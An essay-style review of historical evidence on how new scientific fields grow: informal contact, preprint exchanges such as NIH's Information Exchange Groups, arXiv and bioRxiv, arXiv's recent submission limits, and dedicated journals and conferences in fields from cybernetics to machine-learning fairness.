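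Secrecy was part of the reason. Almost everyone told Collins that visitors were welcome, but some answered questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who did not know what to ask learned little. But even willing builders could not have written complete instructions, because they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they needed very precise machining, which one British group could not manage. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not sharing this information wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

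This is strong evidence about one device, but it comes from only a dozen laboratories, seven in Britain and five in North America. Collins admitted that he had chosen an unusually suitable case, since the technique was new and much of the know-how was visible in the apparatus. He argued that tacit knowledge matters in theoretical subjects too, and he may be right, but a study of laser builders cannot show it. Written instructions can also improve, and a later article gave scale drawings and part numbers for a more advanced model. An American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by telephoning the people who wrote it, and changed the electrode material as a result.

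Personal contact can take up much of an expert's time. One of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that the demands on his time had halted development for a year. The most advanced British laboratory, which had the least to fear from competitors and helped most of the others, came to find the enquiries a burden. Contact also favours people who already have connections. In 11 of the 12 transfers, the laboratories had exchanged information before or had some direct or indirect acquaintance. The other began with a letter, and the relationship was shaky until students started going on placements. A summer course eases both problems, because a few instructors can teach a dozen people at once, including strangers.

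### How innovation-diffusion research declined

The rural sociologists who studied how farmers take up new practices had most of what Mullins thought a group needed. In the group's model study, published in 1943, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked 259 Iowa farmers when they had first planted hybrid seed corn and how they had heard of it. All but two had adopted it within about 13 years, slowly at first and then quickly as neighbours copied each other. Other researchers could repeat the survey in another state or with another product, and many did. The rural sociologists also had posts and students at state agricultural universities, and sponsors who wanted farmers to modernise.

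Their decline by the late 1960s had at least two causes: they lost support during the farm surplus, and there was a feeling that the interesting questions had been answered. These causes are hard to separate, because sponsors are more likely to cut a subject that seems finished, and losing grants makes researchers more likely to call it finished. Crane found that few new ideas appeared in the last decade she studied, which suggests that the subject was running out of interesting questions, but people who cannot get grants also produce fewer ideas.

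The group declined more than the subject did. In 1962 Everett Rogers, who had trained as a rural sociologist in Iowa, published *Diffusion of Innovations*, which brought together some 400 publications and presented the spread of new practices as one general process. Researchers in public health, marketing and communication took it up, and by the 2003 edition Rogers counted more than 5,000 publications. A count limited to papers by rural sociologists would show a decline, even though the total number of papers on the topic grew rapidly. Mullins's stages end with an established specialty, so they don't cover a group that fades while other disciplines take over its ideas.

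In *Scale-Free Identity*, Lietz (2016) found something similar on a larger scale. He collected 25,760 articles on social networks published between 1916 and 2012 and sorted them into five subfields. On average, the words in the articles stayed in use longer than their authors stayed in the field, so the subfields outlasted many of the people who had worked in them. This is a reason to be cautious about declaring a field dead because its founders have left.

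### Testing the stages

Mullins chose the phage group because it had already succeeded. Its members Delbrück, Luria and Hershey had shared a Nobel Prize in 1969, three years before his paper. Harvey complains that Mullins presented his model as general on the basis of a few unsystematic illustrations. The list of common features that Mullins drew up with Griffith has the same problem. If failed groups have a forceful leader and a base as often as successful ones do, these features don't predict success. Mullins's 1973 book on American sociology did include groups that had faded, but only ones that had been prominent enough for him to notice.

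Over twelve years from 1965, Delbrück organised eight workshops on *Phycomyces* at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long. According to the National Academies Press memoir, more than 100 people came. The leader and the place were the same as for phage, and Delbrück was now far more famous, but *Phycomyces* research remained a small subject and led to nothing comparable to molecular biology. A charismatic leader and a summer workshop are evidently not enough. Phage research probably grew more because it offered a simple way to study how genes reproduce, which mattered to the whole of biology. This is a guess from only two cases, and by 1965 many more laboratories were also competing for the same recruits.

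Radio astronomy poses a different problem, because its groups formed in another order. David Edge and Michael Mulkay described its history in *Astronomy Transformed* (1976). After the Second World War, physicists who had worked on radar set up groups at Cambridge, under Martin Ryle, and at Jodrell Bank near Manchester, under Bernard Lovell. Each group began with a leader, a laboratory and equipment, so it was a cluster almost from the start and did not have to grow out of a loose network of pairs and threes. Optical astronomers offered little resistance, and the two kinds of astronomy gradually merged. Mulkay called this kind of growth branching, in which researchers move into unexplored territory without overthrowing anyone.

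Edge had trained as a radio astronomer at Cambridge, so he understood the work unusually well, but he may also have seen its disputes from the Cambridge side. The order of events does not depend on his judgement, however. Radio telescopes are large and expensive, and nobody can build one in their spare time. Phage research needed little more than dishes, bacteria and patience, so scattered friends could start slowly. Mullins's first two stages may therefore describe cheap research better than expensive research.

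Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used a program to identify cases rather than picking them by hand. It sorted 189,000 condensed matter physics preprints, posted on arXiv between 1992 and 2015, into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. For each topic, they drew a month-by-month network linking authors who had written a paper together. Earlier studies of a few fields had found that such networks form in three steps. Authors start in separate groups. These groups then join into one large, loosely connected component, where the path between two authors may run through many others. Finally, new collaborations shorten the average path between authors.

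Of the 50 topics, 22 went through all three steps, 17 formed a large component but had not yet reached the last step, and nine showed little or no sign of forming one. The 22 are 44% of the topics, too few to support Citron and Way's conclusion that a large majority of networks make the full transition. A further ten topics, most of them experimental, formed large components in a bigger database that covers them better. Even with all ten added, the total is 32, or 64%. Random selections of papers behaved quite differently, so network growth alone does not explain the pattern.

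Joint authorship is an indirect but reasonable measure of personal contact. According to *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery*, Mullins and others sent questionnaires to groups of authors in 1977 and concluded that co-authors form social groups. A bigger limitation is that these networks keep every link permanently, so they cannot show a group breaking up. When Citron and Way deleted ties that co-authors had not renewed within two or five years, the large component grew more slowly or never appeared, and in one topic it formed and then began to break up. They also warn that a topic without a dense network may still be a well-established field whose research groups prefer to work separately. Their results support the idea that scattered groups often join up as a field grows, but Citron and Way did not measure leaders, training or opposition, which were the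 more distinctive parts of Mullins's account.

Lietz's history of network research suggests that a field can also change without a small founding group. In 1998 and 1999, physicists published two new models of networks, and many others followed them into the subject. They already had posts, students and journals in physics, so they could skip most of the stages. Many did not cite the social scientists who had studied networks for decades, and they reinvented some older results. One was the rule that well-connected members of a network gain new connections fastest, which Price had proposed as a mechanism years before. The physicists' own venues let their numbers grow quickly but did not put them in touch with researchers who already knew some of these results.

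## Trials of circulating work before peer review

The surveys and case histories describe arrangements that scientists made for themselves, so it is hard to tell what a different arrangement would have done. Better evidence comes from a few trials in which organisers set up a new way of circulating unreviewed work, although none had a control group. The organisers recorded who joined and what they sent, and some also asked members what they had gained.

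### Preprints by post

The largest early trial was the Information Exchange Groups. In January 1961 Errett Albritton, an administrator at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), planned the first group with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. Any member could send NIH a "memo", which might be a preprint, an unfinished draft, a comment on someone else's memo or a complaint. NIH photographed each memo without reviewing or editing it and mailed a free copy to every member of the group. Albritton called this a "continuing international congress by mail".

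*Informal Communication Among Scientists* (Heenan and Weeks, 1971) lists the conditions of membership in the NIH groups. Members had to be active researchers in the group's area, and the group's chairman decided whom to admit. Members also promised to treat each memo as a personal communication and to credit its author if a question of priority arose, so the memos both spread news and recorded who was first. NIH did not send the memos to libraries because it left the permanent record to journals.

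Some of the best-connected biologists saw no need for the groups. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) quotes Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who refused to join because there was already "far too much careless and rapid communication" in his field. Crick had spent much of the previous six years exchanging unpublished papers with a select circle called the RNA Tie Club. Sydney Brenner, a leading molecular biologist, replied that existing informal contacts were enough. They probably were enough for him, but a mailing list offers more to people outside the informal network, like the roughly one third of sleep researchers whom news from Crawford's core could not reach. Green said that the groups kept researchers abroad, including some in communist countries, as well informed as those in North America, and about 42% of members eventually came from outside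 the United States. Even Crick came round, and later circulated a memo containing an important hypothesis about how cells read the genetic code.

The first group, which Price and Beaver studied, grew from 32 members to 386 in four years and had 735 when it closed. After Green described it in *Science* in January 1964, six more groups followed, on subjects from blood clotting to nucleic acids. By February 1967 the seven groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos. Cobb dates these totals to the end of 1965, but they include the 1,472 members of the nucleic acids group, which opened only in 1966.

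In March 1965 Albritton estimated that each copy of a memo cost about $0.10. That December the estimate was about $0.50, including office staff. Sending one memo to 386 members therefore cost between $38.60 and $193. That is not much for one memo, but the total rises steeply as a group grows. If each member writes as often as before, doubling the group doubles both the number of memos and the copies needed of each, so NIH has to post four times as many copies. In late 1965 the programme cost about $160,000 a year, or $89 a member. The projection for the following year was over $400,000, although the cost per copy had fallen to $0.41.

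### What members got from the memos

NIH sent all members a questionnaire at almost the same time as it told them that the groups would close. Cobb reports that 94% of respondents said that reading a memo had helped a research decision, but this counts only those who answered that question. According to Heenan and Weeks, 1,077 of the 3,663 members returned a usable form. The question asked for particular memos by number, and only 483 people answered it. Of these, 456 named a memo that had helped. They were 42% of those who returned the form and 12% of all members.

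The real share was probably well above 12%, because few people remember the number of a memo they read two years earlier, and many who had found memos useful may not have returned the form. The size of the undercount is unknown. Only eight people named a memo that had influenced a decision for the worse.

The evidence on speed is firmer. About two-thirds of respondents said that information usually reached them at least three months before it appeared in a journal, and 37% said at least six months. The nucleic acids group gained the least time, and its most common answer was one to three months. NIH had become slower as the groups grew, and sometimes took two months to send out a memo, about as long as *Science* took to publish a paper.

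Members estimated that they read about 40% of memos in full or in large part. Members of the nucleic acids group, who received about 15 memos a week, read only the title or summary of two-thirds of them. The computer simulation group received less than one a week but read them no more thoroughly, so quantity was not the only problem. The blood clotting and interferon groups read their memos most thoroughly, which NIH attributed to their members having more similar research interests.

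Albritton had also hoped that members would argue with each other, but Cobb found no evidence that debate increased. About 80% of the memos were articles, and journals had already accepted a third of these. When the interferon group asked its members in 1965 how the exchange had sped up their work, only 15 of the 120 who replied chose the option that authors could get useful comments before publication. This may be because a reply through NIH could take weeks, and anyone who wanted to object to a paper could write to its author directly. Members used the groups mainly to see papers early.

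### The editors' ban

At their annual meeting in April 1966, members of the American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal, voted 56 to 39 for a resolution against the immunopathology group. The group had gained over 600 members in little more than a year. The immunologists argued that memos were unrefereed publications and might eventually replace journals. They thought the memos added little, since the same people would later read the same papers in print. They also complained that authors were using the group to claim priority, and that a government agency should not run a service with restricted membership.

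*Nature* attacked the groups that summer as a waste of money and complained that memos were inaccessible, impermanent and uneven in quality. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, later suggested they were "government-subsidised shoddy merchandise".

Specialist editors had more power over authors than either magazine did. In September 1966 the editors of the leading biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any paper that had circulated as a memo and to stop authors from circulating papers that a journal had already accepted. Few scientists would give up a journal article to circulate a memo, so these decisions were enough to end the exchange. In November NIH announced that the groups would close the following March. It said that the experiment had shown the idea to be workable and that the groups had reached the limit of its facilities.

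Green replied in 1967 in "Death of an Experiment". The editors had given three reasons: duplicate publication, copyright infringement, and misunderstandings that might arise from unreviewed work. Green thought these concealed the real reason, that journals would lose prestige if another service delivered the same papers six months to a year earlier. Cobb largely takes Green's side. *Nature* gave this view some support when it promised to cut its own delay to a few weeks and "beat the IEG at their own game".

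In January 1966, eight months before the Vienna meeting, Albritton asked 39 members who also edited journals whether the groups endangered them, and most said no. One of them, John Edsall of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, was passing on the opinion of the same commission of editors that later met in Vienna. In those eight months, over 1,100 scientists joined the new nucleic acids group, which covered much of what these journals published. This sudden growth probably changed the editors' minds, whether they worried more about standards or about their own position.

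Their fear that scientists would abandon journals looks exaggerated. By NIH's count, 91% of members who answered the question still read journals as before. Heenan and Weeks got 58% by excluding people who also ticked an answer that qualified this one. That is still a majority, and most of the memos were on their way to a journal anyway.

The complaint about impermanence was sound. Cobb reports that no archive of the groups exists, nor even a list of the documents they produced. NIH could have answered the complaint by depositing a copy of every memo in a library, though it would have needed a cheaper way to distribute the memos either way. The ban ended the trial before anyone could establish whether faster circulation had led to faster progress, and Heenan and Weeks considered the evidence that it had "at most fragmentary".

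### The group that carried on

One group survived. Its members studied interferon, a substance that cells produce in response to viruses. Of those who voted, 93% wanted to continue, and the American Institute of Biological Sciences supported them. To save money, the group limited memos to eight pages and printed them at a reduced size. It had about 250 members and kept exchanging memos until at least the late 1970s.

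Its survival shows that such an exchange could last without NIH. It also had some advantages over the other groups. At $0.41 a copy, a memo to all 250 members cost about $103, compared with $604 for the nucleic acids group. Its members had been enthusiastic from early on. In the 1965 survey, 100 of the 120 who replied said they were much better informed than before, though Heenan and Weeks distrusted that survey because its questions made the hoped-for answer obvious. Interferon researchers may also have depended less on the journals that imposed the ban, which overlapped most with the two big groups on immunopathology and molecular biology.

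The comparison is therefore only partial. The group was small, keen and perhaps less exposed to the ban, any of which could explain why it lasted. Nobody seems to have checked whether interferon research then progressed faster than research in the areas whose groups had closed.

### Friendships on a computer conference

About ten years later, the US National Science Foundation paid for a trial in which replying was much easier. The Electronic Information Exchange System let scattered groups of 10 to 50 researchers send each other messages and hold written discussions, which a central computer stored so that people could take part at different times. One group, led by Linton Freeman, consisted of social network researchers. He and Sue Freeman used the trial to map the group's own network.

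*The impact of a computerized conferencing system on scientific research communities* (Hiltz, 1981) gives results for 29 members who were asked about each other at the start and again seven months later. There were 812 possible links between them (29 × 28), counting each direction separately because one person may claim a friendship that the other does not.

| Relationship | Share of possible ties at the start | Seven months later |
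|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the person or read their work | 62% | 77% |
| Had met or been in contact | 49% | 68% |
| Friend | 14% | 22% |
| Close personal friend | 5% | 6% |

The number of friendships rose from about 114 to about 179. Close friendships hardly increased, but the few new ones connected groups that had been separate. Chains of close friends linked 96 of the 812 pairs at the start and 221 at the end. The Freemans concluded that a set of cliques was turning into a community.

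The increase in contact is partly automatic, because the questionnaire counted a computer conference as contact. The increase in friendship is more informative, but computer conferencing may not account for all of it. Of the 29 people, 21 had attended a two-day meeting just before the first questionnaire, and some of the friendships may have started there. The Freemans acknowledged that other events might have brought people together. UC Irvine's *Freeman's EIES Networks* describes data on 48 researchers, so the 29 may have been the more committed members.

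Hiltz studied several other groups on the system. Members of most of them reported that their discussions had helped to clarify theoretical disputes, which the posted memos had seldom done. Among members, 28% said they now read more journals and books, and 10% said they read less. Quick replies made debate possible, but many people who were invited dropped out, and Hiltz concluded that a group was likely to fail unless somebody spent an hour or more a day organising it. The reported benefits are the participants' own impressions, and Roehrs's later finding that email left a field's basic structure unchanged is also a reason for caution.

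### How physicists kept their preprints

Physicists also argued over preprints in the mid-1960s, but with a different outcome. The libraries at CERN and the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) already collected particle physics preprints from around the world. In 1965 the theorist Michael Moravcsik proposed a central registry for each area of physics, and the US Atomic Energy Commission soon proposed a Physics Information Exchange. The exchange would send one copy of each preprint to each participating library, which would cost far less than NIH's practice of sending one to every scientist.

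Simon Pasternack, the editor of *The Physical Review*, objected that mass distribution of unedited manuscripts would put journals out of business or turn them into mere depositories. He also doubted that it would save time or money. He suggested instead a registry that would number each preprint and announce it in a weekly list, leaving the author to supply copies. The exchange ran for a trial year in much that form, announcing preprints that readers then had to request from the authors.

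In January 1969 SLAC began to issue a similar list, *Preprints in Particles and Fields*, which had about 1,600 subscribers within a year. A list could grow without the rapidly rising costs that NIH had faced, because each extra subscriber needed only a few more sheets of paper. Editors probably also found a list easier to accept, since it announced papers without printing them.

Paul Ginsparg, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, automated the exchange in 1991 with an email server that distributed the preprints themselves at almost no cost. The server began with high-energy physics, where preprints had been common for decades, and became arXiv as it spread to other subjects. Cobb thinks this gradual growth reassured societies and publishers, who could see that arXiv was not damaging their journals' income or prestige. Physicists also benefited because their libraries had built up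 preprint collections independently, so the practice did not depend on one agency's budget, as the biologists' exchange had.

### Biology from 2013

Biologists made another serious attempt in 1999, when Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, proposed a preprint server called e-Biomed, modelled on arXiv. Individual scientists who responded were overwhelmingly in favour, but journal publishers lobbied hard against it. A federation of biological societies threatened to use its influence in Congress over NIH's budget. The *New England Journal of Medicine* was worried about its subscriptions, but its more serious objection was that doctors might act on a mistaken clinical paper because it appeared to have NIH's authority. Within four months Varmus dropped the preprints and turned to PubMed Central, a free archive of papers that journals had accepted.

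Journal rules had also become stricter since the 1960s. In 1969 the *New England Journal of Medicine* announced that it would not accept papers that had appeared elsewhere, a policy known as the Ingelfinger rule after the journal's editor. The journal later extended the rule to material on websites. An author who posted a preprint risked losing the chance to publish in the journals that mattered most for a career.

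In November 2013 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which had once hosted the phage course, launched the biology preprint server bioRxiv. Schloss (2017) reports in *Preprinting Microbiology* that its staff screen out offensive or unscientific material and that papers usually appear in about a day. The server adds a link to the journal version if there is one. This time the publishers adapted. Prosée and Brown (2025), who both work at the Company of Biologists, recall in *Staying ahead of the curve* that its journals had policies incompatible with preprints until bioRxiv arrived. Two of the journals began to welcome preprints in early 2014, and all of them did by the end of 2016. Preprints nevertheless accounted for only 10.7% of life-science research in 2023.

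Cobb suggests several reasons why the third attempt succeeded. Researchers had grown impatient with long delays, which mattered more because postdoctoral jobs are short. The new servers' operators made it clear that they were distributing papers and leaving certification to journals. Opposition to free circulation had come to look churlish. Universities and funders still judged scientists by which journals they published in, so the journals were in no danger of disappearing.

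Cobb presents these as possible explanations that nobody has tested. The importance of journal titles cannot explain the change by itself, because authors needed journals in 1966 too, and the editors could not have ended the memos otherwise. A more convincing difference is that, by 2013, arXiv had existed alongside physics journals for 22 years. Editors of biology journals could see what had happened to the physics journals, whereas their predecessors in Vienna had to guess what the memos would do to theirs.

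Preprints have sometimes produced the quick criticism that Albritton wanted. In November 2015 a journal paper claimed that 17.5% of the genes of a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, came from bacteria, plants and other unrelated organisms. Eight days later a rival group posted a preprint showing that the result came from contamination. The peer-reviewed version of the preprint appeared nearly four months after that. The case shows why a critic might prefer a preprint server to a journal, since a critic can post a preprint without anyone's permission. Schloss chose this striking case to argue for preprints, however, so it does not show how often such corrections happen.

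### arXiv's limits in 2025 and 2026

The cost of printing limited the Information Exchange Groups. ArXiv has no printing costs, but its volunteers have to check every submission. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would require review articles and position papers to be peer reviewed first. Until then, moderators had accepted such papers at their discretion. According to The Decoder, authors must now supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

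HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* reproduces arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers easy to write, especially papers without new results. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many of the review articles it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule saves moderators from judging whether a review or an argument is any good. However, it applies equally to careful papers by experts, and it moves the work to those venues' reviewers, most of whom are volunteers too.

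The limit on each person's submissions followed a year later. It applies in all subjects and allows two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris reports that submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 requests for support, more than one for every five papers.

Avasthi (2026), who opposes both rules, accepts that the volunteers are under great pressure and notes that submissions to the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years. But she argues that arXiv is making the pace of science depend on how much time its moderators have. Someone who uses AI tools and laboratory automation may now go from a question to a result in days, and the limit delays good work as well as bad. This objection is reasonable against a permanent limit but weaker against a stopgap, which is how arXiv describes the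 policy, because without some restriction the moderators would have to approve papers with less scrutiny or let a backlog build up.

The limit does not appear to have solved the problem in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September. The total might have been higher without the limit, and one month is too short to judge it. But a limit on each person does little about a rise that comes from more people submitting. If that is the main cause, arXiv will need more moderators or a faster way to sort papers.

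## Journals, workshops and conferences founded for new fields

The founders of a new journal or conference usually hope to bring newcomers into the subject and help them make careers there, as well as to circulate papers. But a subject that is growing anyway will also acquire journals and conferences, so a new venue may build a field or only reflect one that already exists. Comparing the venue's founding date with the field's growth helps to distinguish these cases, because a venue cannot have caused growth that came before it.

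### Research programmes as social movements

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated new research programmes as a kind of social movement. They defined a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a programme that other scholars resist. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post about the article, quotes their four propositions. In plainer words, they are:

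1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals object to the main tendencies of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when circumstances give it access to key resources.
3. It is also more likely to succeed if it has more places where its members can recruit others.
4. Its success depends on whether members present their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

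Conferences come under Frickel and Gross's third proposition, along with laboratories, research retreats and university departments. In these settings, committed members meet possible recruits, and a member with some influence can win over colleagues. Journals come mainly under the second proposition. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, Frickel and Gross counted money and opportunities to publish as the two fundamental resources. They also thought that a movement needs less eminent members to organise its conferences and do its editorial work, and that members must eventually get secure university posts.

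Mark Granovetter's paper on weak ties illustrates the fourth proposition. He submitted it in 1969 as a contribution to the study of alienation, and a reviewer objected that he was asking the wrong question about what holds society together. According to Lietz, he got it published in 1973 after dropping alienation and focusing on the earlier research behind his idea. It became the most cited paper in the social sciences. General journals can evidently reject important work when the approach is unfamiliar, but in this case rewriting the introduction helped more than a new journal would have.

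Frickel and Gross drew their propositions from case histories, including those of some failed movements, and offered them as a starting point. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel told Muehlhauser that one can learn little from case studies alone about the wider conditions that produce movements, and that he wanted explicit comparisons. The second and third propositions are especially hard to test because success also brings money, posts and well-attended meetings. They are still a useful guide to what to look for in a venue's history.

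### Cybernetics and game theory

Six attempts to give a new subject its own venue had very different results.

| Subject | First meetings | First journal or full conference | Early size | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | New York, from 1946 | US journal, 1971 | A core of about 20 people | Influential ideas, few lasting university programmes |
| Game theory | Princeton, from 1953 | Journal, 1971 | Four students in a seminar around 1950 | A standard part of economics |
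| Social network research | Toronto, 1974 | Journal, 1978 | About 75 people at the Toronto sessions | A society with 1,200 members by 2007 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Workshop, 2014 | Conference, 2018 | Several hundred at the first conference | A large annual conference |
| Memetics | Symposium, 1998 | Journal, 1997 | No firm figure | Journal closed in 2005 |
| Artificial general intelligence | Workshop, 2006 | Conference, 2008; journal, 2009 | No firm figure | Both continue, outside the mainstream of AI |

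In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers of ILIAD, an alignment conference, cited game theory and cybernetics as precedents for their own publication. They wrote that an initial conference followed by a journal had accelerated or incubated several fields, including these two. The conference did come first in both, but the rest of the claim is doubtful.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, is usually traced to ten conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation held in New York between 1946 and 1953. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, argues that the meetings amplified cybernetics rather than created it. Its main ideas, such as feedback, had already come up at a 1942 meeting on the brain, which excited the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. In his view, the conferences added little to those ideas except the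 name and some information theory.

The meetings also failed to turn the people who came into cyberneticians; they remained mathematicians or psychologists. Core members tended to invite people they knew and agreed with, so the same camps persisted from year to year. Max Delbrück of the phage group came once, at the suggestion of the mathematician John von Neumann, and never wanted to return. Whitaker wrote this account for the website of the American Society for Cybernetics, which had reason to prefer a more flattering one. But hardly any records of the first five conferences survive, so nobody can be very sure what people learned there.

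The first volume of the *Journal of Cybernetics* appeared 25 years after the first Macy conference, though European researchers had started journals by the early 1960s. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) reports that a luncheon club in Washington founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, largely because some officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in the subject. A government grant helped the society start the journal. The society soon fell out with the publisher, lost at arbitration and lost control of the journal, which went on publishing mainly engineering papers while the society's members were turning to biology and the social sciences.

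The society usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate on one branch, "second-order cybernetics", which treats the observer as part of the system under study, and membership fell to about a hundred. The few university programmes in cybernetics mostly closed when their founders retired or died. Umpleby, a former president of the society, blames the field's decline on disagreement over fundamentals and on the organisation of universities by discipline. Some of the founders' work did much better under other names, as computer science and control engineering. The Macy conferences may well have helped to spread ideas, but the case offers little support for founding a journal.

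Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, started from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Game theorists held small conferences at Princeton from 1953, and Morgenstern founded the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 1971. Between those years, game theorists published many of their papers in edited volumes and in journals of mathematics and economics.

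Accounts differ on when game theory took off among economists. Samuelson (2016), in *Game Theory in Economics and Beyond*, describes an isolated niche in the 1960s and 1970s, whose members worked almost entirely on game theory while other economists had little idea what it was. Erickson (2015), in *The World the Game Theorists Made*, likewise dates game theory's revival in economics to the 1980s. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2000) puts the start of its "explosive adoption" in the early 1970s and gives much of the credit to Robert Wilson, a professor at the school. The journal spent its first decade inside the niche if Samuelson is right, but if Stanford is right, the rise began so soon after the first issue that the journal can hardly have caused it.

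The journal did publish some of the work behind the later success. In 1975 it carried Reinhard Selten's paper on how to rule out implausible solutions to a game, a line of research for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. But John Harsanyi, who shared the prize, had published his main papers in *Management Science* in the 1960s, and in 1982 Wilson and David Kreps published theirs in *Econometrica*, which economists of all kinds read. The dedicated journal probably helped specialists develop their methods, while general journals did more to bring those methods to other economists. In *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, a review of Erickson's book and another history, Weintraub stresses how much depended on particular times, places and people, which is a good reason not to treat game theory's history as a recipe for new fields.

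### Social network research

The growth of social network research best shows why a venue matters, partly because earlier groups had studied the subject without forming a single field. Kadushin, in *JoSS Book Review*, summarises a history by Linton Freeman, who founded the journal *Social Networks*. In the 1930s a circle at Harvard mapped who dealt with whom in factories and towns, but its members left for Chicago and Columbia. Another group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had broken up by about 1950. Many of these researchers did not use the word "network", so they did not realise they were working on the same subject. Elihu Katz, who had studied how influence passes from person to person, was surprised when Kadushin told him he was one of the fathers of the field.

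One of the earlier groups had a journal, but this was not enough to establish the subject the first time. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno, who had begun drawing maps of friendships in the early 1930s, founded *Sociometry* in 1937 and persuaded many leading social scientists to take part. His movement had faded by the end of the 1940s. Freeman attributes this to Moreno's personality, saying that he was bombastic, sometimes thought he was God and spent more and more of his time on psychotherapy. The journal survived by becoming a general journal of social psychology.

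In *Networking Network Analysts*, Wellman (2000) describes how he helped organise the second attempt. In August 1974 he and Bev Wellman held eight sessions in Toronto alongside a world congress of sociology, and about 75 people came. The two then spent a year in Britain, where they told each scholar they visited what the others were doing. Wellman decided there must be a better way to spread news than relying on people on sabbatical. In 1977 he started a society, the International Network for Social Network Analysis, with about 175 members and a cheaply stapled newsletter called *Connections*. Membership reached about 300 within two years. Freeman's journal followed in 1978, and an annual conference, the Sunbelt, in 1981.

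Kadushin thinks it mattered that the society and the Sunbelt conference were open. Earlier meetings had been by invitation, which made some people feel like insiders and others feel left out. Anyone could join the society, and at first anyone could give a paper at the Sunbelt. The Macy organisers had chosen their guests in almost the opposite way. Because the Sunbelt was so open, presenting a paper there was little evidence of its quality. Session organisers did their own refereeing and relied on speakers not wanting to embarrass themselves in front of colleagues.

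The dates fit the idea that meetings and a newsletter connected groups that already existed. The society's rapid growth is weaker evidence of recruitment than it might seem, because many of its first members had been studying networks for years. Around the same time, Harvard and the University of California, Irvine, also became centres for training students, researchers settled on the word "network", and computer programs made the methods usable by people with little mathematics. Kadushin gives weight to all of these changes, and it is impossible to tell from one history which of them the field needed.

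Wellman's account also raises a problem for using the case to test theories of new fields. In a chapter on network analysis in his 1973 book on American sociology, Nicholas Mullins named an intellectual leader but described the post of organisational leader as vacant. Wellman read this and saw a career opportunity, so the field came to match Mullins's model partly because Wellman had read about it.

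### Fairness and open access in machine learning

In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at the conference now called NeurIPS, where it could draw on an existing audience. The workshop ran every year until 2018. In February 2018 researchers in the area held a separate conference at New York University, with published proceedings. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, and is now called FAccT.

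It published influential work from the start. *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented at the first conference, tested three companies' programs for telling men from women in photographs. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The organisers later let authors leave full papers out of the proceedings, which helped lawyers and social scientists who needed to publish in their own disciplines' journals afterwards.

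However, interest in algorithmic fairness had grown a great deal before 2018. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Theorists soon proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. The conference gave these researchers a place to meet and let lawyers and computer scientists read each other's work, but it did not create the demand. The early workshops are more likely to have recruited people, since they began when the subject was small. They also let organisers find out, at little expense, whether enough researchers would come.

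Machine learning already had conferences and a journal, *Machine Learning*, which dated from 1986, when Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues started the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2000. They wanted a journal that anyone could read free online. In October 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board resigned in a public letter, objecting to the publisher's restrictions on access and supporting the new journal. The new journal had already been publishing for about a year, although people sometimes say that the resignation created it.

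The resignation gave the new journal a reputation. Outsiders trust a journal partly because of who edits it, so forty well-known editors could transfer much of that trust in one letter. The new journal soon became one of the most respected in the field. Its success shows that a community with established editors can replace its journal on better terms, which the cybernetics society failed to do when it lost the arbitration. The example is less helpful to a new field, which has few editors whom outsiders know.

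### Venues that closed or stayed small

Memetics was an attempt to explain culture by treating ideas, or "memes", as things that copy themselves and compete as genes do. Richard Dawkins suggested the word "meme" in 1976. The online, peer-reviewed *Journal of Memetics* opened in 1997, a year before the subject's first symposium, and closed in 2005. In its last issue, Bruce Edmonds, who had helped run the journal, argued that the analogy with genes had failed to produce substantial results. Three years earlier he had asked memeticists for, among other things, one conclusive case study, and he thought nobody had supplied it.

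Another group of researchers studied cultural evolution with mathematical models and, later, experiments. They had no society of their own until the mid-2010s and published in anthropology, biology and psychology journals. Their field grew while memetics died out. The comparison shows that a field can last for decades without its own journal, and that having one is not enough to sustain a research programme that lacks results. It does not prove that the journal harmed memetics, because the two groups also differed in their methods.

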